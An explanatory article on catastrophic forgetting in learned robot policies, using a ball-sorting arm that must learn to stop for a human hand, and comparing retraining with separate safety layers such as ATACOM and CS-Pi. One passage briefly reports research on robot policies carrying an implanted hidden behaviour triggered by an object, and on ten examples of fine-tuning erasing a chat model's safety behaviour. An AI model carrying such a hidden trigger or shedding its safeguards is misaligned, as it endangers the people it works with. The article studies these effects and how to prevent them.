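# Adding a safety behaviour to a trained robot without erasing its old skill

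## A robot that sorts balls and must learn to stop for a hand

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a system on a new skill makes it lose much of an earlier one. Researchers described it in small neural networks at the end of the 1980s, and it is still a problem in training robots. It matters for safety because a robot that needs a safe behaviour usually has a job already. Teaching it the safe behaviour can make it worse at that job, and training it for another job later can weaken the safe behaviour.

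In this illustrative example, a robot arm takes coloured balls from a tray on a table and puts red ones in the right-hand bin and blue ones in the left-hand bin. It learned this skill through training rather than from a program that spelled out its movements. People will now be working at the same table, so the arm must also stop whenever a hand is within its reach. No published experiment appears to pair exactly these two behaviours, and the arm's success figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

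*Human–robot cooperation in sorting of randomly distributed objects* (Jezierski, Łuczak and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that sorts coloured balls on a test stand with industrial arms, a camera and a suction gripper. A person drops a ball of each colour into a container while the camera records where it lands, and the robot then sorts the rest. The controller is a hand-written program with six states, including grabbing, carrying and releasing. It detects the operator's hand to learn which colour goes where, but it has no state for stopping when a hand is in the way. A programmer could add a seventh state and a condition that leads into it without changing the code for grabbing. In a learned controller, sorting and stopping share one set of numbers, so changing those numbers to teach stopping can also change how the robot sorts.

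### How a robot policy learns

Those numbers belong to the policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. For the ball sorter, the input is a camera picture, perhaps with the positions of the joints. The output is a short list of numbers that specify how far to shift the gripper in each direction, how to turn it, and whether to open or close it. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated arms for which each movement consists of seven such numbers. The policy's weights are adjustable numbers that determine which output each input produces. The largest robot policies have billions of them. Everything the policy has learned is in the weights, and usually no single weight stands for "red" or "right-hand bin".

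Training changes the weights in small steps. In one step, the training program runs the policy on a handful of examples and measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. This measure is the loss. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

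A training run consists of thousands of these steps. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from the weights of an already trained model.

A person can supply the wanted outputs. In imitation learning, an operator steers the arm through the task many times, and each recording pairs the camera images with the operator's movements. For *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 500 recordings of each single-arm task by having operators move a "leader" arm that the robot's arm copied. If the operator moved the gripper 2 cm to the right and the policy outputs 1.5 cm for the same images, the error is 0.5 cm, and the next training step slightly reduces it.

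Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The arm attempts the task and receives a reward of 1 if the ball lands in the proper bin and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the movements from well-rewarded attempts more likely. Hu and colleagues trained their policies with this kind of success-or-failure reward. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, notes that imitation has practical advantages on a physical robot because nobody has to design a reward and there is less risk from exploratory movements. An arm that learns by trial and error to stop for hands will sometimes fail to stop, so training should use a dummy or simulated hand.

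Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build these large policies on models already trained on images and text, then usually train them further on big collections of robot demonstrations. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the red balls in the right-hand bin", and outputs movements, often several at a time in a sequence called an action chunk. If a hand appears just after the policy has produced a chunk, the robot will carry out the rest of it unless something interrupts it. Sorting two colours of ball hardly requires a VLA, but recent experiments on forgetting mostly use them.

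*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the usual benchmark for such experiments. It has 130 simulated robot-arm tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations, divided into four suites. One suite varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, with ten tasks each. The fourth mixes these variations across 100 tasks. None of the suites varies whether a person stands near the robot.

### Sorting, stopping and choosing between them

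After the safety training, the arm's owner wants it to sort as well as it did before, but to stop whenever a hand is in the way. It also shouldn't stop when no hand is there.

The robot will not stop for a hand unless it is trained to. In *Tripwire*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran four pretrained robot policies in a simulated kitchen, with and without a simulated person who got in the way, moved objects or worked close by. With the person present, all four succeeded less than half as often. The strongest fell from 61.9% to 20.8%, and it touched the person in roughly half of all episodes. Part of that fall comes from counting any contact as failure, but the contacts are what matter here. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025), a person moving freely in view of working VLA-driven arms did not affect their performance, as long as the person didn't cover or interrupt the workspace. The paper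 reasonably counts this as robustness, but it also means that the arms' movements did not depend on whether a person was there.

The published experiment closest to the ball sorter concerns forbidden tasks rather than hands. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took VLAs that could already do the LIBERO tasks and taught each one to hold still on a single prohibited task while continuing to do the others. Their method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation, reuses the old demonstrations of the prohibited task. It keeps the camera images and the instruction, replaces each recorded arm movement with a command for no motion, and holds the gripper target constant within each chunk. The policy trains on these altered demonstrations together with the unaltered demonstrations of the permitted tasks.

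In two of the suites, completion of the prohibited task fell from 100% to 3.4% and 0.3%, while success on the permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% and from 94.2% to 93.1%. When the researchers left out demonstrations of the permitted tasks and trained the policy only to hold still, the prohibited task stayed suppressed, but success on the permitted tasks was zero in both suites, a failure that a test of stopping alone would not detect.

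The same study shows why "stop" needs a careful definition. Several policies that other methods had trained to avoid a prohibited task did avoid it from the starting position, but some finished it when they took over from the original policy partway through. When the task was switching on a stove, they finished it in every episode after a mid-task takeover. Hands tend to arrive while an arm is already moving, so a ball sorter that had practised stopping only from rest might also fail to stop partway through a movement. Other policies left the task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding. For the ball sorter, a reasonable definition of stopping is that the arm stays where it is and keeps hold of any ball it has.

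In the LIBERO tests, the written instruction identifies the task, and so whether the policy should act or hold still. This is a large difference from the ball sorter, whose instruction is still "sort the balls" when a hand comes over the table, and only the picture has changed. Liu and colleagues have one test closer to this, on policies with an implanted hidden behaviour that a particular object triggers. In that test, demonstrations with and without the hidden behaviour can have the same instruction. After training, the hidden behaviour's success rate fell from 87.5% to zero. This is an encouraging sign that policies can switch behaviour based on what the camera shows, though a planted object in a simulator is presumably an easier cue than a real hand, which may wear a glove or be half out of sight.

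### The sums of 1989

The problem is older than VLAs. McCloskey and Cohen published the classic demonstration in 1989, when neural networks were a popular model of human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they first trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two, and kept testing it on the first set throughout this second round.

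Within the first five learning trials on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the ones correctly. Early in the training on the twos, it even got 1+2 and 2+1 wrong, although those sums appear on both lists.

This forgetting seemed "catastrophic" in comparison with people's. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for instance) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They gradually forgot the old pairs. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, its recall of the old pairs collapsed. The network learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had room for all the pairs, and the forgetting came from learning one list after the other.

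French also describes early work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network needed to relearn lost material. Often it needed very little time, which suggests that something had survived. Later work found cases where this did not hold. Present-day robot policies can also recover quickly. According to *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a few steps of fine-tuning can bring back a skill that a VLA seems to have lost. Such quick recovery would make the ball sorter easier to repair, but it would not prevent the sorter from failing during a shift.

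The early collapse of a tiny network on addition sums is a poor guide to how a modern robot will behave. Results on modern robots vary widely. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on five real single-arm tasks in a row, with no protection against forgetting. The average score on the first four tasks fell from 99 out of 100, measured just after the policy had learned each one, to 18 at the end. Hu and colleagues also trained VLAs on one task after another without protection, but they used reinforcement learning in simulation, and performance on three LIBERO suites fell by an average of one percentage point or less. The two studies differ in tasks, training method and setting, so neither figure can be applied to the ball sorter without further argument.

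### Putting a number on the loss

Comparisons like that one need a common measure. The basic quantity is the success rate, the share of rollouts that end in success, where a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Suppose the ball sorter's record looks like this:

| | Sorting | Stopping for a hand |
|---|---|---|
| After learning to sort | 95% | not yet trained |
| After the safety training | 60% | 90% |

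Negative backward transfer (NBT) is the average drop in success on earlier tasks after later training. Sorting is the only earlier task here, so NBT = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. A positive value means forgetting. Backward transfer (BWT) is the same change with the opposite sign, so it is −0.35. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced BWT in this form in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* and noted that a large negative value is also called catastrophic forgetting.

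With more than two tasks, BWT and NBT no longer differ only in sign. BWT compares each earlier task's success right after training on it with its success at the end. NBT, as Liu and colleagues define it in the LIBERO paper, averages the drop over every later stage. If a third round of training brought sorting back up to 90%, BWT for sorting would be −5 points, while NBT would be the average of the two drops, 35 and 5, which is 20 points, or 0.20. The paper's printed formula also divides by the total number of tasks, including the last, which has had no chance to decline. Counting the last task as zero would make the ball sorter's two-task NBT 0.175, so the average here covers only the earlier tasks.

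Differences in units can mislead readers even more. The LIBERO paper gives NBT as a fraction, so 0.3 means a loss of 30 percentage points. Hu and colleagues give it in percentage points, so the 0.3 they report for one suite means a loss of about a third of a point. Zhu and colleagues award partial credit for tasks that the robot half completes, so their points are not strictly success rates.

Neither measure shows whether the robot learned anything new. That ability to go on learning after training is called plasticity. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) measures it as the average performance on each task just after the policy has learned it. The ball sorter scores 92.5%, the average of 95 and 90, even though its sorting has since collapsed. An average over both behaviours at the end would also partly hide that loss. A policy can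 also forget little while learning little. If its weights never changed, its NBT would be exactly zero, but it would never learn to stop for a hand. Hu and colleagues tested a method that limits forgetting by holding important weights near their old values. On one LIBERO suite, forgetting stayed below one point, but average success rose only from about 57% to 66%, compared with 81% for unprotected training.

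## Why learning the second behaviour damages the first

A controller with three weights is enough to show how training a robot arm to stop for hands can make it worse at sorting. It is far simpler than any real policy, so we can follow the damage one step at a time.

### Three weights

Suppose that software has already reduced each camera picture to two numbers. The colour c is +1 for a red ball and −1 for a blue one, and h is 1 if a hand is present and 0 if not. The controller computes a single output:

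output = w1·c + w2·h + w3·c·h

An output of +1 moves the ball all the way to the right-hand bin, −1 moves it all the way to the left-hand bin, and 0 means stop. The last term is colour multiplied by hand, so it is zero whenever the table is clear.

The trained sorter has the weights (1, 0, 0). Its output is c, so it sorts perfectly and ignores hands. Its owner now trains it further, using only scenes with a hand. Half of them have a red ball and half a blue one, and the target output is always 0.

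At the first step, the red ball gives an output of 1 and the blue ball −1, so the errors are 1 and −1. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for each weight is the error times the number that weight multiplies. In the red scene, all three weights multiply 1, so the slopes are 1, 1 and 1. In the blue scene, they multiply −1, 1 and −1, and the error is −1, so the slopes are 1, −1 and 1. The average slopes across the two scenes are 1, 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are (0.9, 0, −0.1).

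A red ball with a hand present now gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The error has shrunk by a fifth, so the next step is a fifth smaller, and so on:

| Training steps | w1 | w2 | w3 | Output, red ball with hand | Output, red ball without hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0 | −0.18 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
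| End | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Blue balls give the same figures with the opposite sign. By the end, the arm stops for hands, but on a clear table it lets go of every ball halfway to the bin. (If some later piece of software looked only at the sign of the output, sorting would survive, because red is still positive and blue still negative. A policy whose outputs are distances has no such margin.)

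The weights (1, 0, −1) would do both jobs perfectly. Without a hand the output is c, and with a hand it is c − c = 0. So the controller had enough capacity for both behaviours, but the training data contained no scene without a hand. When a hand is present, c and c·h are the same number, so w1 and w3 have the same slope at every step and each makes half of the correction. Adding clear-table scenes, which is the idea behind replay, would change that because any fall in w1 would cause an error in those scenes and push w1 back up.

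Any weights with w2 = 0 and w1 + w3 = 0 stop the arm for hands. Training ended at (0.5, 0, −0.5) because that is the nearest such point to (1, 0, 0), about 0.71 away, while (1, 0, −1) is 1 away. More generally, when a linear model has more weights than a task needs, training it until the error is gone leads to the solution closest to the starting weights. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) build on this result in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Even though they assume that a single setting of the weights solves all the tasks, they construct sequences of tasks in which forgetting is as bad as possible.

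A training step on one scene changes the output for another by an amount that depends on their overlap. Each scene is a list of three numbers, (c, h, c·h). A red ball alone is (1, 0, 0), and a red ball with a hand is (1, 1, 1). The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is 1 for these two scenes. If it were 0, a step on one scene would leave the output for the other unchanged. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) uses the same sum to model the last layer of a large network, with the network's internal features in place of c, h and c·h.

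The overlap therefore depends on how the controller describes a scene. Suppose we replace the first input, c, with a number that equals c when the table is clear and 0 when a hand is present. The three weights can still produce exactly the same behaviours as before, but a sorter that ignores hands now has the weights (1, 0, 1). Training on hand scenes alone lowers the third weight to 0 and leaves the first unchanged, so the arm ends up sorting and stopping perfectly. A VLA's internal description of a scene comes from earlier training rather than a designer's choice, and practice on an empty table does little to separate scenes with a hand from scenes without one.

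### Tasks that are partly alike

In the original controller, sorting depends on w1 alone, while stopping depends on the sum w1 + w3 (and on w2, which stays at 0). As directions in the space of weights, w1 and w1 + w3 are 45 degrees apart. If they were 90 degrees apart, training for one behaviour would not affect the other. If the angle were zero, both behaviours would depend on the same combination of weights, and if one setting suited both, learning the second behaviour would require no further change. Evron and colleagues found that intermediate angles lead to the most forgetting after a single pass through two tasks.

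Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in image recognition, where two results seemed to conflict. A network that first learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it then trained on two more objects than when it trained on two animals. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together, training on two more objects damaged its old object classes more than its animal classes. Their explanation is that only the second network had needed to represent animals and objects differently. Its animal classes were therefore different enough from the new objects to escape most of the damage, while its old object classes were at the intermediate similarity that causes the most forgetting. When they blended images from an old and a new task in varying proportions, forgetting was greatest at an intermediate mixture.

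They could also reduce forgetting by adding a third class of miscellaneous pictures to the first round of training, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently. This resembles the change of inputs in the three-weight controller. Extra capacity did much less. Networks with up to about ten times as many weights were more accurate, but training on the second task cost them nearly the same share of their accuracy on the first. (Large pretrained robot policies do seem to suffer less interference than small ones.)

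Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced the peak at intermediate similarity in a small network with room for both tasks. They also pointed out that tasks can be alike in the features they need from the input or in their readout, which is how they turn features into answers. For example, telling odd digits from even ones and then small digits from large ones takes the same features but a different readout. Counting blue squares and then red circles takes different features but can use the same readout.

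Each task had its own output layer in that study, so learning the second task never overwrote the first task's readout. The ball sorter has one set of outputs for everything it does. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, analysed this less protected case for a linear network that learns two tasks in turn, and obtained a short formula:

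retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

Here a is the similarity of the input features and b the similarity of the readouts, each between 0 and 1. A retention of 1 means that the first task survives intact, and 0 means that the network is no better at it than before any training. The formula gives these values:

| | Same readout (b = 1) | Partly similar (b = 0.5) | Unrelated readout (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
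| Unrelated inputs (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly similar inputs (a = 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Same inputs (a = 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A network retains the old task if the new task uses new inputs, whatever the new outputs are. If the inputs are familiar but the outputs are unrelated to the old ones, the network ends up worse at the old task than an untrained network. Hiratani checked this prediction on a non-linear network with pictures of handwritten digits. Scrambling the pixels for the second task left retention of the first high, while changing the outputs paired with the pictures pushed it below chance.

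In Lee and colleagues' networks, forgetting set in faster when the readouts were similar, roughly the opposite of Hiratani's result. The separate output layers may explain the difference. Hiratani's model seems more relevant to a robot with one set of outputs, though it is a linear model with random tasks.

### The same instruction and nearly the same picture

A robot learning to stop for a hand has to respond to familiar inputs with a completely different action. The hand may cover only a small part of the picture, and the instruction has not changed.

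The ball sorter differs slightly from Hiratani's worst case in two ways. In the worst case, identical inputs require unrelated outputs, so no weights could satisfy both tasks. In the ball sorter, the hand may take up only a small part of the picture, but it changes the input enough for the weights (1, 0, −1) to do both tasks. The formula also assumes that new outputs are drawn at random, whereas the stop command is always the same. The −1 in the table is therefore too pessimistic for the ball sorter, but the effect should be in the same direction.

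Benchmark tasks are easier to keep apart because their instructions differ. In LIBERO, "Turn on the stove" and "Put the bowl on the plate" require different movements in similar scenes, but the words change much of the policy's input. In Hiratani's terms, the instructions make the inputs less similar. A policy that forgets little on LIBERO might therefore forget much more when its second task is a safety behaviour with no instruction of its own. No experiment seems to have tested this directly.

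*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) provides some indirect evidence from classifiers. It separates "deep" forgetting, in which the internal features no longer distinguish the old classes, from "shallow" forgetting, in which the features still do but the output layer gives wrong answers. When all tasks shared one output layer, much of the forgetting was shallow. The gap between the two kinds was far smaller when each task had its own output layer, but that works only if something identifies the task. The ball sorter has shared outputs and nothing to identify the task. If the result carries over, its features could still distinguish red from blue while its movements went wrong.

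The nearest parallel on real robots comes from Zhu and colleagues, who also trained a VLA on ten tasks that alternated between one arm and two. They began with an amount of replay that had worked well when all the tasks were of one kind, but in the mixed sequence, performance on the two-armed tasks got much worse once training moved on to one-armed tasks. They suggest that because one arm is idle throughout a one-armed task, training suppresses that arm's outputs, including those that the two-armed tasks need. They did not test this explanation separately, and they also suspect that two-armed coordination is more fragile in general. They dealt with the problem by replaying more of the old data, especially from two-armed tasks.

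An idle arm is much like an arm that is learning to stop, since the target output throughout training is no movement in both cases. A more extreme case is the VLAs that were trained only to hold still on a prohibited LIBERO task and then failed at every permitted task, even though those tasks had different instructions. The training data contained no examples of the permitted tasks, so holding still was always the correct response.

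Neither experiment varied step by step how similar the old and new behaviours were. Ramasesh and colleagues did vary similarity this way, but with pictures, so the claim that intermediate similarity is the most harmful remains untested on robots.

### Lost or only hidden

The three-weight controller still has some of its sorting skill. Its w1 is still positive, so it responds to red and blue in opposite ways, and doubling its outputs on a clear table would restore the old behaviour. If w1 had fallen to zero, scaling the outputs could not make the controller tell the colours apart again. Someone counting balls in bins would see failure in both cases.

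In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to test whether a language model that fails at an old task has lost the knowledge behind it. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so the copies could only answer correctly from knowledge that had survived. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150, and to 96% for the model at the end of its training on the new people.

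They call this spurious forgetting, because the model still had the facts but no longer applied them to the question. The same can happen to a safety behaviour. In another of their tests, training on ten examples lowered a chat model's safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised it to about 99%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small language model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns, with a separate list of possible answers for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though none of its facts reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift common to all the old facts, which pushed the model's outputs towards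 the second list. Subtracting that shift removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

After the collapse, a larger pretrained language model recovered the old facts by itself when the new facts were arbitrary, because it eventually had to learn each new fact separately and the shift common to all of them got in the way. When the new facts shared a useful hint, such as the kind of product suggesting the kind of manufacturer, the shift remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. Removing a single direction from each weight update brought most of the old facts back.

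For the ball sorter, this suggests that longer training on stopping alone won't repair the sorting. Every example has the same answer, "don't move", so a common push towards that answer remains useful throughout training. This conclusion is an extrapolation from recalling facts to moving an arm, and Palit and colleagues expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on realistic data than in their deliberately extreme minimal model.

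### Swapping parts and relearning tasks

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* provides direct evidence for robots, mostly from Pi0, a pretrained VLA with about three billion weights. Pi0 has a vision-language part, which processes the pictures and the instruction, and an action part, which turns the result into movements. The researchers trained it on LIBERO tasks one after another, replaying only about 0.2% of the old data so that it forgot a lot. They saved a copy of the policy after each task.

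To find out what the policy had lost on task 3, for example, they then swapped parts between the copies saved after task 3 and after task 4. One hybrid had the newer vision-language part and the older action part, and the other had the reverse. Both did worse on task 3 than the copy saved after task 3, but better than the copy saved after task 4. In all four suites, the newer vision-language part did more harm than the newer action part. The harm was greatest in LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks with varied scenes. Replacing the action part made very little difference in the suite that varies only the object, where the movements are much alike.

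The training set-up may partly explain why the robot's forgetting appears to come mainly from changes in its image encoder and language model. The researchers trained all the weights of Pi0's image encoder, but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the language model and the action part. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small pair of added matrices per layer, so the image encoder had more freedom to change. The two parts of a hybrid had also never been used together before, which could cause some failures by itself.

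Studies of other networks have traced forgetting to different layers. In Ramasesh and colleagues' image classifiers, the layers nearest the output changed most, and resetting them to their old values restored much of the lost accuracy. Zheng and colleagues traced the loss in their language model mainly to the layers nearest the input. Protecting one particular part of a policy may therefore not protect the old skill.

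In the relearning experiment, the researchers took the vision-language part from after the next task and retrained the policy on the earlier one. They counted the training steps it needed to get back to its earlier peak success rate, as a share of the original training time, and did the same with a small policy of about 15 million weights, trained almost entirely from scratch:

| LIBERO suite | Pi0 | Small policy |
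|---|---|---|
| Varied layout | 6.6% | 136% |
| Varied object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Varied goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

A figure above 100% means that relearning the task took longer than learning it the first time. This was true of the small policy in three of the four suites, so it had apparently kept little of use there. With varied goals it needed only 33% of its original training, so it did not always start again from nothing. Pi0 needed about a tenth of its original training or less, roughly 600 to 1,050 steps per task compared with 10,000 originally, which is good evidence that it had kept much of what it needed.

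When a robot is already at work, a skill that would return after 600 more training steps does not protect someone whose hand is on the table now. Somebody also has to notice that the skill is gone. Misplaced balls are obvious within minutes, but a failure to stop may go unnoticed until a person reaches in. The relearning experiment also used the complete set of old demonstrations, which the robot's owner may no longer have.

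Relearning the first behaviour can also damage the second. Suppose the owner of the three-weight controller notices the dropped balls and retrains it from (0.5, 0, −0.5) on clear-table scenes only. In those scenes w2 and w3 multiply zero, so only w1 changes, and the weights end at (1, 0, −0.5). The arm sorts perfectly again, but a red ball with a hand present now gives an output of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the arm carries the ball halfway to the bin instead of stopping.

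Another round of training on hands leads to (0.75, 0, −0.75), and another round of sorting to (1, 0, −0.75), so each pair of rounds halves the remaining error. Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting fades in linear models if the tasks keep returning, in a fixed cycle or at random, and some setting of the weights solves them all. Until the forgetting fades, an arm that goes back to work after a round of sorting practice will still move when a hand is in the way.

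## Whether to train the safety behaviour or put it in a separate layer

In the three-weight controller, all the damage came from changing the weights. The arm can stop for a hand without changing any of them if it has a safety layer, a separate component that checks or changes the policy's movements before the robot carries them out. For this controller, the layer could be a single multiplication:

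final output = (1 − h) × output of the policy

When a hand is present, h is 1 and the final output is 0. When the table is clear, h is 0 and the policy's output passes through unchanged. The weights stay at (1, 0, 0), so the arm sorts as it did before, and nobody needs to replay old data.

The robot's owner should first decide whether a separate layer can provide all of the safety behaviour. If it can, the robot needs no further training, so it won't forget its old skill. The layer can still lower the success rate by blocking a movement the task needs, but switching it off restores the old performance at once.

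### From Brooks's robot to a layer with a veto

The idea of separating a safe behaviour from the rest of a robot's controller is about as old as research on catastrophic forgetting. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) built a controller in levels. The lowest level kept the robot from touching objects, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore. Brooks debugged the lowest level thoroughly and never altered it when adding another, so new abilities could not damage the code for avoiding collisions. However, the higher levels could suppress signals inside the lower ones, whereas a safety layer must be able to override the other layers.

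Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, gave it that priority. In their design for personal robots, a control layer chooses the movements, and a separate set of if-then rules can slow or block any motor. One example rule allows movement near a person only if the person is at least 100 mm away and

speed × stopping time + minimum distance < distance to the person

If a robot moves at 250 mm/s, takes 0.4 seconds to stop and has a minimum distance of 100 mm, the person must be more than 200 mm away. The rule also requires at least 75% confidence in the distance reading. The design treats moving forwards and moving backwards as separate actions, so a robot can back away from a person even when it isn't allowed to move forwards. If one rule requires slowing down and another requires stopping, the robot stops.

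When the researchers deliberately introduced faults into the controller, the safety layer consistently caught them. They also describe two weaknesses that still matter. The layer took up to half a second to react, long enough for a gripper moving at 250 mm/s to travel 12.5 cm. Both layers can also fail together if they rely on the same faulty sensor. For example, if a ball sorter's policy and safety layer share one camera, both could miss a gloved hand.

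### Turning an unsafe movement into a permitted one

Multiplying by zero is enough to enforce a "stop" rule. A rule such as "keep out of this region" still allows many movements, and a good layer should change the policy's movement no more than necessary. ATACOM, a method from safe reinforcement learning, does this by restricting the robot to directions of movement that satisfy every rule. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) attached ATACOM to two pretrained robot policies in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*.

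First, somebody has to write each rule as a smooth function g of the robot's state that is zero or negative as long as the robot obeys the rule. If the gripper must not go more than 30 cm to the right, g is its position in centimetres minus 30. The layer also needs a model of how commands move the robot, for which the arm's geometry is usually enough. From these, it works out which directions are open to the robot in its current position, and then computes

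safe movement = drift correction + error correction + B × policy's movement

The matrix B changes the policy's movement to follow the permitted directions. The drift correction compensates for motion that would happen even without a command. The error correction steers the robot back if it has already broken a rule, perhaps because somebody pushed it, and is zero otherwise.

In a simplified example, the gripper is 2 cm from the flat side of a forbidden box-shaped region. The policy commands 10 cm/s along the side and 10 cm/s towards it. A separate safety layer might leave the speed along the side unchanged and cut the speed towards it to 2 cm/s, then to 1 cm/s when the gripper is 1 cm away, and to zero at the surface. The gripper then slides along the region's surface without entering it.

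The layer recalculated its corrections 60 times a second, while the policy supplied 15 commands a second. A fast layer with a fast sensor can interrupt an action chunk that the policy produced before a hand appeared.

### Air hockey with and without the layer

Tölle and colleagues tested the layer, ATACOM, on air hockey, where a robot arm has to hit a puck into a goal. The mallet must stay on the table surface, the arm must not strike the table, and the joints must stay within their limits. They fine-tuned Octo, a pretrained robot policy, for 50,000 steps on 500 trajectories from a conventional planning program. They tested saved copies from different stages of training in 500 simulated episodes, with and without ATACOM.

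Octo followed the rules at every stage with the separate safety layer but kept breaking them by a wide margin without it, even though its training data contained safe demonstrations. Its success at scoring rose similarly in both cases, so the layer had little effect on the skill.

A shorter paper from the same group, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), describes a test on the physical robot. The unprotected policy's violations increased with further fine-tuning, and that policy scored less often than the protected one. The simulation study does not report such an increase, so it may depend on the set-up. In both studies, the policy got better at its task without learning to stay within the limits.

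The group also fine-tuned Pi0 on about 300 demonstrations of picking up fruit, balls and other objects, and ran it on a real arm. The layer modelled the arm as a set of spheres and kept each one outside boxes drawn around the obstacles. The arm often hit the table or knocked obstacles over without the layer, but every run with it was safe. Success rose slightly on the easiest task, because the arm got a better grip when it didn't crash into the table, and fell somewhat on the hardest one. Successful attempts took 25 seconds on average, up from 23. The researchers drew the boxes themselves, so the experiment shows that the layer can keep the arm away from obstacles when the boxes are correct, but not that a robot can produce correct boxes unaided.

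### Corrections that spoil the task

The simplest correction, moving the policy's output to the nearest permitted one, can keep the robot safe but stop it from doing its task. An arm may clear an obstacle and then miss the object it was reaching for, because the policy would hardly ever have chosen the corrected movement. In *CS-Pi*, Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) measured this effect and found a way to reduce it without changing any weights.

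Their method is for flow-matching policies such as Pi0.5, the successor to Pi0. These policies start from random numbers and adjust them in several small steps until they form an action chunk. Different random numbers can lead to different chunks, one passing to the left of an obstacle, say, and another to the right. CS-Pi draws a chunk and, if it is unsafe, finds the nearest safe one. The robot does not carry that one out straight away. CS-Pi mixes it with fresh random noise and lets the policy finish the chunk again from there:

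new start = n × nearest safe chunk + (1 − n) × noise, where n = k / (k + size of the correction)

With k = 50, a correction of size 12.5 gives n = 0.8, so the new start is four parts safe chunk to one part noise. A larger correction adds more noise, which gives the policy more freedom to switch to the other side of the obstacle. The loop ends when the policy itself produces a safe chunk. If it hasn't done so after a set number of rounds, the robot carries out the nearest safe chunk.

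In simulation, an arm had to take a cube from a shelf and put it on a table, with obstacles that were absent from its training:

| | Reached the cube | Collided | Finished the task safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 75.3% | 80.0% | 3.3% |
| Nearest safe chunk | 58.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| CS-Pi | 84.7% | 3.3% | 81.3% |

The simple correction prevented most collisions but also made the arm miss the cube more often. This loss of skill looks like forgetting, although the weights are intact. CS-Pi avoided the loss. On a real arm with Pi0.5, safe success was 10% without a layer, 40% with the simple correction and 55% with CS-Pi. Each was tested in only 20 trials, so the difference between the two methods, 8 successes against 11, is too small to show which is better.

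A few collisions remained in the shelf test, and the scenes were static. On the real arm, the system located the obstacles only once, at the start of each rollout, so it would have missed a hand that entered the scene later.

### Training the policy together with its layer

Another way to avoid spoiled movements is to keep the layer switched on during training, so that the policy gets used to it. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, did this with flow-matching policies. Their layer acts on each small step by which the policy turns random numbers into a chunk. If a step would cross a limit, the layer shortens it:

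scale = min(1, room left before the limit / length the step would use up)

Suppose a joint angle in the unfinished chunk is 0.8, its limit is 1.0, and the next step would add 0.5. Only 0.2 remains before the limit, so the layer multiplies the whole step by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A chunk that starts within the limits therefore stays within them. During training, shortening the step also changes the gradients, so the policy learns to turn and follow a limit instead of pushing against it.

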